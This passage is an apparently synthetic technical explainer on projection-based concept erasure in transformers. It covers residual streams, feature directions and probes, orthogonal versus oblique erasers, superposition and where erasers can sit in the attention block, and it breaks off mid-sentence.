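# Projection-based concept erasure in transformers: how linear maps remove feature directions from attention outputs and the residual stream

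## The residual stream, attention outputs and feature directions

Concept erasure is the removal of information about a chosen attribute, such as gender or part of speech, from the vectors that a neural network computes. Projection-based erasure does this with a projection matrix, which is a square matrix P with P² = P, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Such a matrix sends some directions to zero and leaves others unchanged. Researchers have used projections on word vectors, on the outputs of text encoders and inside transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. Whether a projection removes the intended information depends on where that information lies, so this section begins with how a transformer stores and moves vectors.

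### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. An embedding table supplies the starting vector. Every layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, a token's vector x is

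x = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far.

An attention output combines information from several tokens, while an MLP output comes from a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron) that works on one token at a time. The width d of x is the same in every layer, and ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer contributes stays there until another adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, clearing space for later layers. A later layer can also put back a direction that was removed at an earlier one.

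The individual coordinates of x have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling that most models apply to a vector before a layer uses it. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept such as gender to occupy a single coordinate, so researchers look for concepts as directions in the stream.

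### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K and a value matrix W_V, which map width d down to a smaller head width, and an output matrix W_O, which maps back up to d. For a token t, the head goes through these steps:

1. It computes a query q_t = W_Q x_t, and a key k_i = W_K x_i for every token i up to and including t.
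2. It turns the dot products of query and keys into attention weights, a_{t,i} = exp(q_tᵀk_i) / Σ_j exp(q_tᵀk_j). The weights are positive and sum to one.
3. It computes a value vector v_i = W_V x_i for each of those tokens.
4. It takes the weighted sum r_t = Σ_i a_{t,i} v_i.
5. It multiplies by the output matrix, and the model adds W_O r_t to x_t.

Most working models also divide each dot product by the square root of the head width before step 2. Elhage and colleagues omit this division, as do Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. Omitting it doesn't change what the head can compute, since W_Q can absorb the constant.

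For example, suppose a model with a stream of width 3 and a head of width 2 processes the text "she laughed". The stream vectors are x_she = (2, 1, 0) and x_laughed = (0, 1, 2), and the first coordinate represents female gender. The query for "laughed" is (1.1, 0), and the keys for "she" and "laughed" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products are 1.1 and 0, and their exponentials are about 3 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives "she" a weight of 0.75 and "laughed" a weight of 0.25.

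Let W_V keep the first two coordinates and drop the third. The value vectors are (2, 1) for "she" and (0, 1) for "laughed", and their weighted sum is 0.75 × (2, 1) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 1). Let W_O put the first number into coordinate 1 of the stream and the second into coordinate 3. The head's output is then (1.5, 0, 1), and the vector for "laughed" becomes (0, 1, 2) + (1.5, 0, 1) = (1.5, 1, 3).

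Before the head ran, the vector for "laughed" held no information about gender. Afterwards, its gender coordinate is 1.5. Attention heads move information between tokens in this way, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the movement has two separable parts. The attention weights determine which tokens the information comes from. The product W_O W_V determines what information is carried and which direction it is written in, so a direction f at the source token arrives as a multiple of W_O W_V f. In the example, gender keeps its coordinate, but whatever coordinate 2 represented moves to coordinate 3, which shows that a concept can lie along different directions before and after a head.

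The outputs of a layer's attention heads add, so a component that is sizeable in each head's output can nearly cancel in the total. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained very small models on a symbolic version of sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is the name that does not repeat. A one-layer model with a single head split its probability about evenly between the two names, while one with two heads was always right. In the two-head model, one head's output lay mostly along the sum of the two name vectors and the other's along the correct name minus the incorrect one, so the incorrect name roughly cancelled when the outputs were added.

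### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the stream goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. Under linear representation, the vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_m f_m.

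Here f_i is a feature direction and c_i is its feature coordinate. Under linear accessibility, each feature also has a vector w_i for which the dot product w_iᵀx is close to c_i.

Researchers train a probe to look for such a w in data. They collect vectors x from a running model, label each with its value of the concept Z (say, noun or verb), and fit a simple classifier or regressor to the pairs. If the probe is linear, it computes wᵀx + b. A two-class classifier predicts the class from the sign of this number, while a regressor uses the number as its estimate of Z.

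The probe w and the feature direction f differ whenever feature directions are not perpendicular. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. To make their example numerical, let f_cat = (1, 0) and f_happy = (1, 1), and take a text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 3, so that x = (5, 3). The dot product of x with f_cat is 5, which mixes the two features. The probe w_cat = (1, −1) gives 2, the correct cat strength, because it is perpendicular to f_happy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that the two vectors change differently under a change of coordinates. If x becomes Ax for an invertible matrix A, then f becomes Af, while w has to become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same readings. The difference between w and f matters for erasure because a matrix that sends w to zero need not send f to zero.

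*Difference of means* finds a direction with less computation than training a classifier, by subtracting the average vector of one group of examples from that of another. The instructions for a software agent in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) specify this method with 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word carrying the concept (gender, for instance). The dot product of a new vector with the resulting direction gives a score whose sign shows which side of the concept the vector is on and whose size shows how strongly.

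Trained probes can memorise. A part-of-speech probe, for example, may score well by learning a label for each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a second probe on a control task that gives each word type a random label, and counts only the margin by which the real probe outscores the control.

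### How far the linear picture holds

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Researchers have found much support for the weak version, including linear directions for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political perspective and many grammatical contrasts. Whether a feature appears linear can depend on how researchers define it. In a small model trained on Othello game records, linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. In two language models, relations that are common in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, but rare ones, such as company and chief executive, did not.

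Days of the week and months of the year are the best-known exception to the idea that each concept has one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that both lie in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifted towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether it is continuous. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a weekday's vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing the vector along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. Either way, the concept occupies a plane, so a projection has to remove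 the whole plane to erase it, because removing a single direction would leave the plane's other dimension intact.

Garg and colleagues prove that if only k of m features are active in any one text, a width d of order k² log m is enough to read all of them linearly, so m can be far larger than d. When m exceeds d, the feature directions cannot all be linearly independent, and removing one will usually remove part of others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes that directions can change from layer to layer and are rarely exactly perpendicular.

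Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version of the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as one of the features it never covered. They want each claim to specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset, which seems the right standard for erasure too. The theorems about linear erasure do not depend on the hypothesis, because they concern what a linear predictor can extract from given data. Extending their conclusions to the network itself does rely on the hypothesis, because the network's later layers are not linear. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasure, makes this extension when it suggests that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary because networks seem to encode features in linear subspaces.

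### Two reasons to erase a concept

One purpose of erasure is to keep a predictor from using an attribute. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hiring and loan decisions, which should not depend on race, gender or age. If the last layer of a classifier is linear, and no linear function of its input predicts gender, then that layer cannot use gender. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this does not in general guarantee other forms of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups.

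Erasure is also used to find out whether a model relies on a concept. A probe cannot settle this, because a vector may contain information that the model does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the concept and observing how the model's behaviour changes. In BERT, a language model from 2018, a linear probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when they erased that information from the final vectors, the model's accuracy at predicting words it had already seen in the input went from 94.0% to 94.2%, which indicates that the model was not using the information, at least at that point in the network.

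If an eraser removes too little, a hiring model can still use gender. Removing too much is a problem when testing whether a model relies on a concept, because researchers may attribute damage to the loss of that concept when it came from losing something else.

### From hand-picked directions to learned ones

The line of work starts with word vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word regardless of context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News, which completed analogies in the manner of the paper's title. They chose ten word pairs by hand, among them she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and took the difference within each pair. The differences were not parallel, partly because words have several senses ("to grandfather a regulation"), but their first principal component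 explained far more of the variance than any other. They took this unit vector g as the gender direction. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they replaced its vector u by

u − (gᵀu)g = (I − ggᵀ)u

and rescaled the result to length one. The matrix I − ggᵀ is an orthogonal projection: it removes g and keeps everything perpendicular to it. Words that are gendered by definition, like "queen", kept their gender component. A further step adjusted pairs such as "he" and "she" so that every neutral word stood equally far from both.

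*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the gender bias in word vectors remained after the projection, even though the projection had worked completely by the measure Bolukbasi and colleagues had defined. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted their projected vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the projection. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words recovered the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

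Part of the problem was using a single direction. Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions, most of which people would not think to pick by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns these directions from labelled data by repeatedly training a linear classifier and projecting out its weights. In 2023, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) gave a formula for the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers applied projections inside the attention block, where information is still moving between tokens.

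## When a matrix can remove some feature coordinates and keep the others

If a residual-stream vector is a sum of feature directions, erasing a concept exactly means deleting its term from the sum and leaving the other terms as they were. Put the feature directions in the columns of a matrix F and their coordinates in a vector c, so that x = Fc. Let S be the set of features to erase and K the set to keep, and let F_S hold the columns of F that belong to S. The eraser has to be a matrix P with

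P f_i = 0 for every i in S, and P f_j = f_j for every j in K.

A matrix that keeps only the coordinates in K maps x to Σ_{j∈K} c_j f_j, whatever the values of the coordinates. Such a matrix exists for only some sets of directions.

### The existence condition

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding them. A matrix P with the two properties exists exactly when the span of the erased features and the span of the kept features share only the zero vector.

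To see that the condition is necessary, suppose P exists and a vector v lies in both spans. Then Pv = 0 because v is a combination of erased features, and Pv = v because v is also a combination of kept features, so v = 0.

To see that it is sufficient, suppose the spans share only zero, and take a basis of each. The two bases together are linearly independent, because any dependence between them would produce a nonzero vector lying in both spans. Add further vectors until the collection is a basis of the whole d-dimensional space. A linear map can take any values on a basis, so let P send the basis vectors of the erased span to zero and leave all the others unchanged. This P has both properties, and P² = P, so it is a projection. (In infinite-dimensional spaces the argument needs an extra assumption, that the sum of the two subspaces is closed, which *Sampling and Reconstruction in Different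 Subspaces by Using Oblique Projections* (2013) includes. In a space of finite width it always holds.)

Checking the condition requires looking at combinations of features, not just pairs. Suppose the erased feature is (1, 1, 0) and the kept ones are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Neither kept feature is a multiple of the erased one, but their sum equals it, so P would have to send (1, 1, 0) both to zero and to itself. Linear dependence within one group is allowed. For example, if the directions for the seven weekdays lie in a plane, they are linearly dependent, but a projection can still remove the plane and keep the other features as long as no nonzero combination of the kept features lies in it.

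### Orthogonal and oblique projections

Every projection has a range, the subspace it keeps, and a null space, the subspace it sends to zero. Together they determine the projection, as *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008), a survey of signal processing, explains. In an orthogonal projection they are perpendicular, so choosing the null space also fixes the range. In an oblique projection they meet at some other angle. Erasing f only requires f to be in the null space, so we can still choose the range. *LEACE* chooses it to make the edit as small as possible. Here we choose a range that contains the features we want to keep.

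When the features are linearly independent, there is a formula for the eraser. Define

G = F(FᵀF)⁻¹

and call its columns g_1, …, g_m the dual vectors. Multiplying out gives GᵀF = I, so g_i has dot product 1 with its own feature and 0 with every other. It follows that g_iᵀx = c_i exactly. The probe (1, −1) for "cat" in the previous section was a dual vector, with "happy" as the only other feature. The eraser is

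P = I − F_S G_Sᵀ = I − Σ_{i∈S} f_i g_iᵀ.

The matrix takes the dot product of the input with each unwanted feature's dual vector and subtracts that multiple of the feature's direction. A kept feature direction has a dot product of 0 with all of these dual vectors, so it is unchanged. An erased feature direction has a dot product of 1 with its own dual vector and 0 with the others, so the subtraction removes it completely. Vectors perpendicular to every feature direction are also unchanged, because the dual vectors lie in the span of the feature directions.

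If the features are perpendicular unit vectors, FᵀF is the identity and G equals F. The eraser is then an orthogonal projection like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors. Otherwise, each dual vector depends on the whole list of features, and adding a feature can change every dual vector. Building an oblique eraser therefore requires knowing which features to protect in addition to the directions to erase, which are enough for an orthogonal eraser.

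### A worked example

The unit vectors f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8) meet at about 53 degrees. Erasing f₁ with the orthogonal projection I − f₁f₁ᵀ sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns f₂ into (0, 0.8). The squared length of f₂, the feature being kept, therefore falls by 36%, from 1 to 0.64.

For the oblique eraser, the dual vector of f₁ is g₁ = (1, −0.75), since its dot product is 1 with f₁ and 0 with f₂. The matrix I − f₁g₁ᵀ has rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1). It sends f₁ to zero and leaves f₂ unchanged, since (0.75 × 0.8, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). It therefore maps x = 2f₁ + 3f₂ = (3.8, 2.4) to (1.8, 2.4) = 3f₂, whereas the orthogonal projection maps x to (0, 2.4).

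The two outputs hold the same information, because each depends on x only through its second coordinate. A newly trained probe could recover the strength 3 from either. But the difference matters to the rest of the transformer and anything else downstream whose weights are already set. A neuron with weights along f₂ would receive 3 from the oblique output and only 1.92 from the orthogonal one.

The oblique projection keeps f₂ intact, but it can lengthen other vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. For example, it sends (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), which is 1.25 times as long. This happens because (0, 1) equals 1.25f₂ − 0.75f₁, where the two terms partly cancel, and the projection removes the f₁ term and leaves 1.25f₂.

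The largest possible stretch is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the features, and here sin θ = 0.8. With groups of features, θ is the smallest angle between the kept subspace and the erased one, a general result that *On condition numbers of symmetric and nonsymmetric domain decomposition methods* (2019) states for use in numerical analysis. Both kinds of projection do worse as the features align:

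| Angle between f₁ and f₂ | Squared length f₂ loses (orthogonal) | Largest stretch (oblique) |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 1.00 |
| 53° | 36% | 1.25 |
| 30° | 75% | 2.00 |
| 10° | 97% | 5.76 |
| 1° | 99.97% | 57.3 |

An orthogonal projection damages the kept features, while an oblique one protects every feature on the list but may magnify anything else in the vector, such as noise or unlisted features. When the removed and kept directions are 10 degrees apart, a stray component of length 1 can come out almost six times as long. The oblique eraser is therefore the better choice when the list of kept features is reliable and the angles are moderate, but it is risky when two concepts lie almost along the same line.

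### Erasing a direction and blinding a probe

The conditions Pf = 0 and wᵀP = 0 on an eraser P are easy to confuse. Pf = 0 means that f is in the null space of P, so P removes everything the model added along f. If wᵀP = 0, the range of P is perpendicular to w, and the probe w has the same output for every vector after erasure.

In the example, the probe that gives the correct f₁ coordinate is g₁ = (1, −0.75). Projecting out g₁ orthogonally, instead of f₁, gives a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The probe g₁ then gives zero on every output, but the matrix maps f₁ to (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6f₂. This adds the erased concept to the f₂ coordinate, so x = 2f₁ + 3f₂ becomes 4.2f₂ and a new probe along f₂ picks up both concepts.

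The opposite mismatch occurs when the orthogonal projection removes f₁. The output (0, 0.8c₂) no longer depends on c₁, but its dot product with g₁ is −0.6c₂. Someone monitoring only the old probe, g₁, would see its value vary and might conclude that the erasure had failed, even though the variation comes from c₂.

An orthogonal projection P is symmetric, so wᵀP = 0 is equivalent to Pw = 0. P therefore meets both conditions exactly when the subspace it removes contains both f and w. If P removes only one direction, w must be a multiple of f, and a dual vector is a multiple of its feature only when that feature is perpendicular to all the others. Removing the plane spanned by f and w also works, but this removes a second dimension, which would leave nothing in the two-dimensional example. The oblique eraser P = I − f₁g₁ᵀ meets both conditions while removing only one dimension, since g₁ᵀP =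 g₁ᵀ − (g₁ᵀf₁)g₁ᵀ = 0.

Probes trained on data also point away from the feature direction, often for the same reason as dual vectors. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that when data consist of a signal and a distractor, the best weight vector is perpendicular to the distractor, so its direction depends largely on the distractor. Units of measurement can have a similar effect. In a two-dimensional simulation, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) multiplied the axis carrying the concept by 1,000. The logistic regression weight on that axis shrank in proportion, so the weight vector turned away from the concept's direction, which had not changed.

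*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the direction in which vectors move when a concept changes the "pattern", and the best linear probe the "filter". If the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to find the directions, an eraser I − fgᵀ with gᵀf = 1 removes all linearly readable information about the concept exactly when f is the pattern, whichever g is used. Projecting out the filter generally leaves a correlation that another linear probe can find, so projecting out a classifier's weights once is seldom enough, and INLP has to repeat the step.

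The two conditions can differ widely in practice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems in eleven languages to estimate a ten-dimensional "language subspace" from each language's average vector, then projected it out of the middle layers of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained to identify the language before the projection fell to between 24.3% and 35.7% accuracy in three of the models, but the probe for the fourth, R1-Distill, kept 94.6% accuracy. Probes trained after the projection identified the language more than 99.7% of the time in all four models.

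In the same three models, removing the directions of highest overall variance, found without language labels, also lowered the old probes' accuracy substantially, so the drop was not specific to language. Removing random directions left accuracy at 100%. A drop in an existing probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been removed. Retraining a probe is a more informative test, though the result applies only to the kind of probe trained.

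### More features than dimensions

Language models probably have more features than dimensions (superposition), so their feature directions are not all linearly independent. FᵀF then has no inverse, so the formula for dual vectors cannot be used, and exact removal may be impossible with any formula.

If we add a third feature f₃ = (0, 1) to the example, then f₁ = (f₂ − 0.8f₃)/0.6, so any matrix that leaves f₂ and f₃ unchanged also leaves f₁ unchanged. More generally, if the kept features span the whole space, the only matrix that leaves them all unchanged is the identity, which erases nothing. Under superposition, a matrix can remove features exactly only if they lie outside the span of the kept ones, and few will when many features share the space.

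#### How much damage the overlaps allow

Approximate removal is still possible, and the overlaps between features limit its cost. Let all features have length one, and remove f₁ orthogonally. Besides c₁f₁, the projection takes away

(Σ_{j≠1} c_j f₁ᵀf_j) f₁,

which belongs to the kept features. If at most k of them are active, none has a coordinate larger than 1 in size, and no overlap f₁ᵀf_j exceeds μ, the length of this loss is at most kμ. Garg and colleagues use the same bound for the error in reading a feature with its own direction. With 20 active features and overlaps of 0.05, the loss could reach 1, as much as a whole feature at full strength. That worst case requires every contribution to have the same sign. If the signs are random, the typical loss is nearer √20 × 0.05, or 0.22.

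The Welch bound also sets a minimum for the overlaps. When m unit feature vectors share d dimensions, the average squared overlap between different features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For 40,000 features in a space of width 4,000, this is about 0.0225%. Erasing one feature may therefore remove very little of each kept feature, but the total squared length lost, averaged over the choice of feature to erase, is at least about nine times the squared length of a single feature.

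Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, connect these overlaps to a model's output. They compare an actual intervention on one feature with an ideal one, which changes that feature by δ and affects no others. In their linear setting, the average squared difference between the two outputs is at most a baseline term for the interference present before the intervention, plus a constant times δ²(m − 1) times the mean squared overlap. This is only an upper limit, so large overlaps need not cause a large error. The theorem assumes that the model reads each feature using that feature's own direction, although a dual vector might do better.

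Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the overlaps between feature directions by training. They inserted a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, halfway through Gemma 2 2B. Without a penalty on overlap, the 65,536 directions did not become close to perpendicular. Increasing the penalty steadily lowered the overlaps, and the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems did not fall significantly. In one example with the penalty, they swapped the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model still reached the answer of 624 pages to a problem about writing letters, but it called the letter writer Aquaman.

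#### When overlap overstates the damage

A matrix can sometimes remove one feature and keep the others even when their directions overlap heavily. An oblique eraser I − f₁wᵀ subtracts (wᵀf_j)f₁ from a kept feature f_j, so the change depends on the overlap between f_j and the probe w. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the feature directions point nearly the same way, yet every feature is still linearly readable to within a chosen error. The features share one large component, and the probes share a different one that is nearly perpendicular to it. Projecting out one feature orthogonally would then remove most of every other feature, while an oblique eraser would barely change them. But the construction needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if all features and probes have length close to 1, each probe must nearly align with its feature, and different features must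 be nearly perpendicular.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two features as the product of their overlap, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features that overlap heavily but never occur together therefore have zero effective interference. A fixed projection can still damage such features, because it removes the part of f₂ that lies along f₁ even in texts where the erased concept is absent. But the expected damage also depends on how the features are used, and it is small if the kept features that overlap with f₁ are rarely active or weak.

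Interference can also be measured by its effect on newly fitted probes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) defines it as the share of one concept's recoverability that is lost when LEACE erases another. Recoverability is how much a newly fitted probe improves on a constant guess. In the worked example, f₁ and f₂ have an overlap of 0.6, but this share is zero if their coordinates are uncorrelated and there is no noise, because a new probe can read c₂ perfectly from the second coordinate. The measure captures what no linear probe can recover after the erasure, but not how much the erasure disturbs a network whose weights stay the same.

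*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes unwanted content from image generators, giving priority to the features it keeps. The researchers attribute the collateral damage from earlier methods to superposition. They use a sparse autoencoder to find the features for unwanted content, then look for harmless features whose activity shifts most when they remove the unwanted ones. The method subtracts only the part of the unwanted direction that is perpendicular to those harmless features. On a standard set of risky prompts, it reduced the nude body parts detected in Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from 646 to 5, while a score for how well images match ordinary prompts went from 31.34 to 31.33.

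This is a different compromise from exact oblique removal. With f₂ protected and the subtraction at full strength, x = 2f₁ + 3f₂ loses 2(f₁ − 0.6f₂) and becomes 4.2f₂, the same output as projecting out the probe g₁. The dot product with f₂ is unchanged, but 1.2 of it still comes from the unwanted concept. The image tests show that this was enough to stop the content from appearing, which is a weaker requirement than removing the information.

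### Shrinking a direction instead of removing it

Some methods reduce a feature's strength without taking it to zero. For a unit vector f, the matrix I − λffᵀ with λ between 0 and 1 multiplies the component along f by 1 − λ. If λ = 0.9, a tenth of the component remains, and multiplying it by ten restores the original. The matrix has an inverse, so it is not a projection and destroys no information. Punglia and colleagues note that classes a linear classifier could separate before this partial removal remain linearly separable afterwards. At λ = 1, the component along f is removed completely and the matrix has no inverse.

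A conceptor is a soft filter that applies such shrinking in many directions at once. It uses the covariance matrix R of vectors recorded while the concept is present, and a setting α called the aperture:

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

Along a direction in which the data have variance v, the conceptor C multiplies by v/(v + α⁻²), and its complement I − C multiplies by 1/(1 + α²v). I − C therefore shrinks high-variance directions more, but none of its factors is zero at a finite aperture α, so it always has an inverse. It is an invertible change of coordinates like those in the previous section, and a probe with suitably changed weights and constant gives the same scores as before.

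Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, compared this with actual erasure in two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven traits, among them sycophancy and humour, they collected vectors under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They trained a new probe after every edit and tested it on held-out questions. The figures are averages over all models and traits, and 0.5 is chance:

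| Edit before training a new probe | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.893 |
| Conceptor complement | 0.893 |
| LEACE, removing 1 dimension | 0.663 |
| Random projection, removing 1 dimension | 0.893 |
| INLP, removing 20 dimensions | 0.669 |
| Random projection, removing 20 dimensions | 0.891 |

The random projections show that losing dimensions does not by itself explain the drop under LEACE and INLP. The conceptor result is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the aperture used (0.05) no direction shrank by more than about 17%, or 0.2% in Llama, and almost any probe would still have worked after so little shrinking. The argument that stronger shrinking would not erase a feature either rests on the algebra, which holds at every finite aperture. In practice, a very strong shrink could still make a probe trained on limited data fail, since training usually penalises the large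 weights needed to undo it.

Shrinking can affect a running model even though it erases nothing, because the later layers' weights are not refit. Razdan and Balamurugan also tested for this effect, using a version of the edit that doubles the shrunken deviations from the trait's average vector. The doubling outweighed the shrinking, so every direction grew by a factor of at least 1.66. They generated 480 pairs of responses, one in each pair with the conceptor and one without, and applied the same doubling to both. The text differed in 285 pairs, but including the conceptor did not consistently weaken the traits.

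## Where in the attention block the projection is applied, and what each place removes

The output of one attention head at token t is

Σ_i a_{t,i} W_O W_V x_i.

An eraser P can act on the input to W_V, on the value vectors inside the head, on the attention output, or on the whole residual stream after the model adds that output. The same P removes different things in each place. This section uses grammatical number (whether a noun is singular or plural) as its example. Let f be the feature direction for number, and let g be the vector for which gᵀx is the number coordinate of an activation x, with gᵀf = 1. The eraser is then P = I − fgᵀ.

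### One head, four placements

In this example, the stream has width 3 and the head has width 2. Coordinate 1 holds grammatical number, with positive values for plural. So f = g = (1, 0, 0), and P sets coordinate 1 to zero. Coordinate 2 marks nouns that follow a numeral, as in "three keys", and coordinate 3 holds something unrelated. The noun "keys" has the vector (2, 1, 0) and its verb has (1, 0, 1). The verb attends only to the noun, with weight 1.

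Let W_V have rows (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which gives the noun the value vector (3, 2). Let W_O write the vector's first entry into coordinate 1 of the stream and its second into coordinate 3, so the attention output is (3, 0, 2). The 3 in coordinate 1 is the sum of 2 from the noun's grammatical number and 1 from the numeral, which is good evidence of a plural. The 2 in coordinate 3 is the noun's number again, written in another direction.

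| Where the projection acts | Attention output | Verb's vector afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (3, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 3) |
| Input to W_V | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Value vectors | (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 2), depending on the matrix | (2, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 3) |
| Attention output | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Whole stream | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 3) |

Applying P to the input of W_V stops the head from copying anything from the noun's number coordinate to any part of its output. The head can still write along f using other evidence, such as the numeral. Applying P to the attention output removes everything the head writes along f, whatever its source, but the noun's number still gets through in coordinate 3. If M = W_O W_V, the input placement turns M into MP and the output placement turns it into PM, which are equal only when M and P commute. Applying P in both places gives PMP, which outputs zero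 in the example.

When applied to the whole stream, P also removes the 1 that the verb's number coordinate held before the layer ran. But coordinate 3 still contains the noun's number, and a newly trained probe could detect it there. It is therefore safer to choose the removed directions from vectors recorded where P will act.

### Folding the projection into the output matrix

The attention weights are just numbers, and P is linear, so

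P Σ_i a_{t,i} W_O v_i = Σ_i a_{t,i} (P W_O) v_i.

Applying P before the head mixes the tokens gives the same result as applying it after. Projecting the output is therefore the same as replacing W_O with P W_O, and the model then runs with no extra step. If the layer also adds an output bias b, then b must be replaced with Pb, because P(W_O r + b) = (P W_O) r + Pb. Leaving b unchanged would add the same multiple of f to every token, which carries no information about number but shifts the input to later layers.

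A layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so P can be applied to the output matrices of all the heads or only some. An affine eraser also adds a constant vector after multiplying by P. This constant should be added once, in the shared bias, rather than in each head. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so a constant added to every token's contribution passes through the weighted sum unchanged, and twelve heads would add it twelve times.

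This folding can be harmless, as it is with the centring step of LayerNorm. Before a layer reads a vector, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, which is an orthogonal projection that removes the all-ones direction. In the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a LayerNorm precedes every block and the final output, so nothing reads that direction. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) therefore folds the same projection into each head's W_O, which leaves the model's output unchanged. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) applies it to the bias as well. If C is the centring matrix, then CC = C, so centring a vector when a head writes it changes nothing if the next layer will centre it anyway. Folding in an eraser for number, by contrast, changes the model because later layers read number.

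The same multiplication works on the output matrix of an MLP. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) uses it to remove 256 dimensions associated with gender stereotypes from the MLPs in layers 21–29 of LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers. The paper also proves that, among all matrices whose outputs on given inputs are perpendicular to the removed subspace, P times the ordinary least-squares fit is the best least-squares fit to a set of targets. Applying this result to a trained model assumes that training had already found the ordinary fit, which is not guaranteed.

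In that experiment, the coefficient measuring how strongly stereotypes about professions influenced the model's choice of pronoun fell from 0.235 to −0.005. The coefficient for factual gender, which the model ought to use, also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038. Folding P into a weight matrix is exact, but it also removes any wanted signal that lies in the erased subspace.

### Projecting inside the head

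Value vectors have the head's width, often 64 or 128, so the d × d matrix P cannot multiply them. A direction found in the residual stream does not carry over to them directly either. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) translated the summed value vectors of GPT-2 medium's heads into lists of the words they favoured. These lists overlapped with the words favoured by the layer's output only after the vectors were multiplied by W_O, and the overlap grew in deeper layers. Katz and Belinkov conclude that the entries of a value vector act as coefficients on the columns of W_O.

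Suppose instead that a smaller matrix Q acts inside the head, which then writes W_O Q r in place of W_O r. This does the same job as P on the output if

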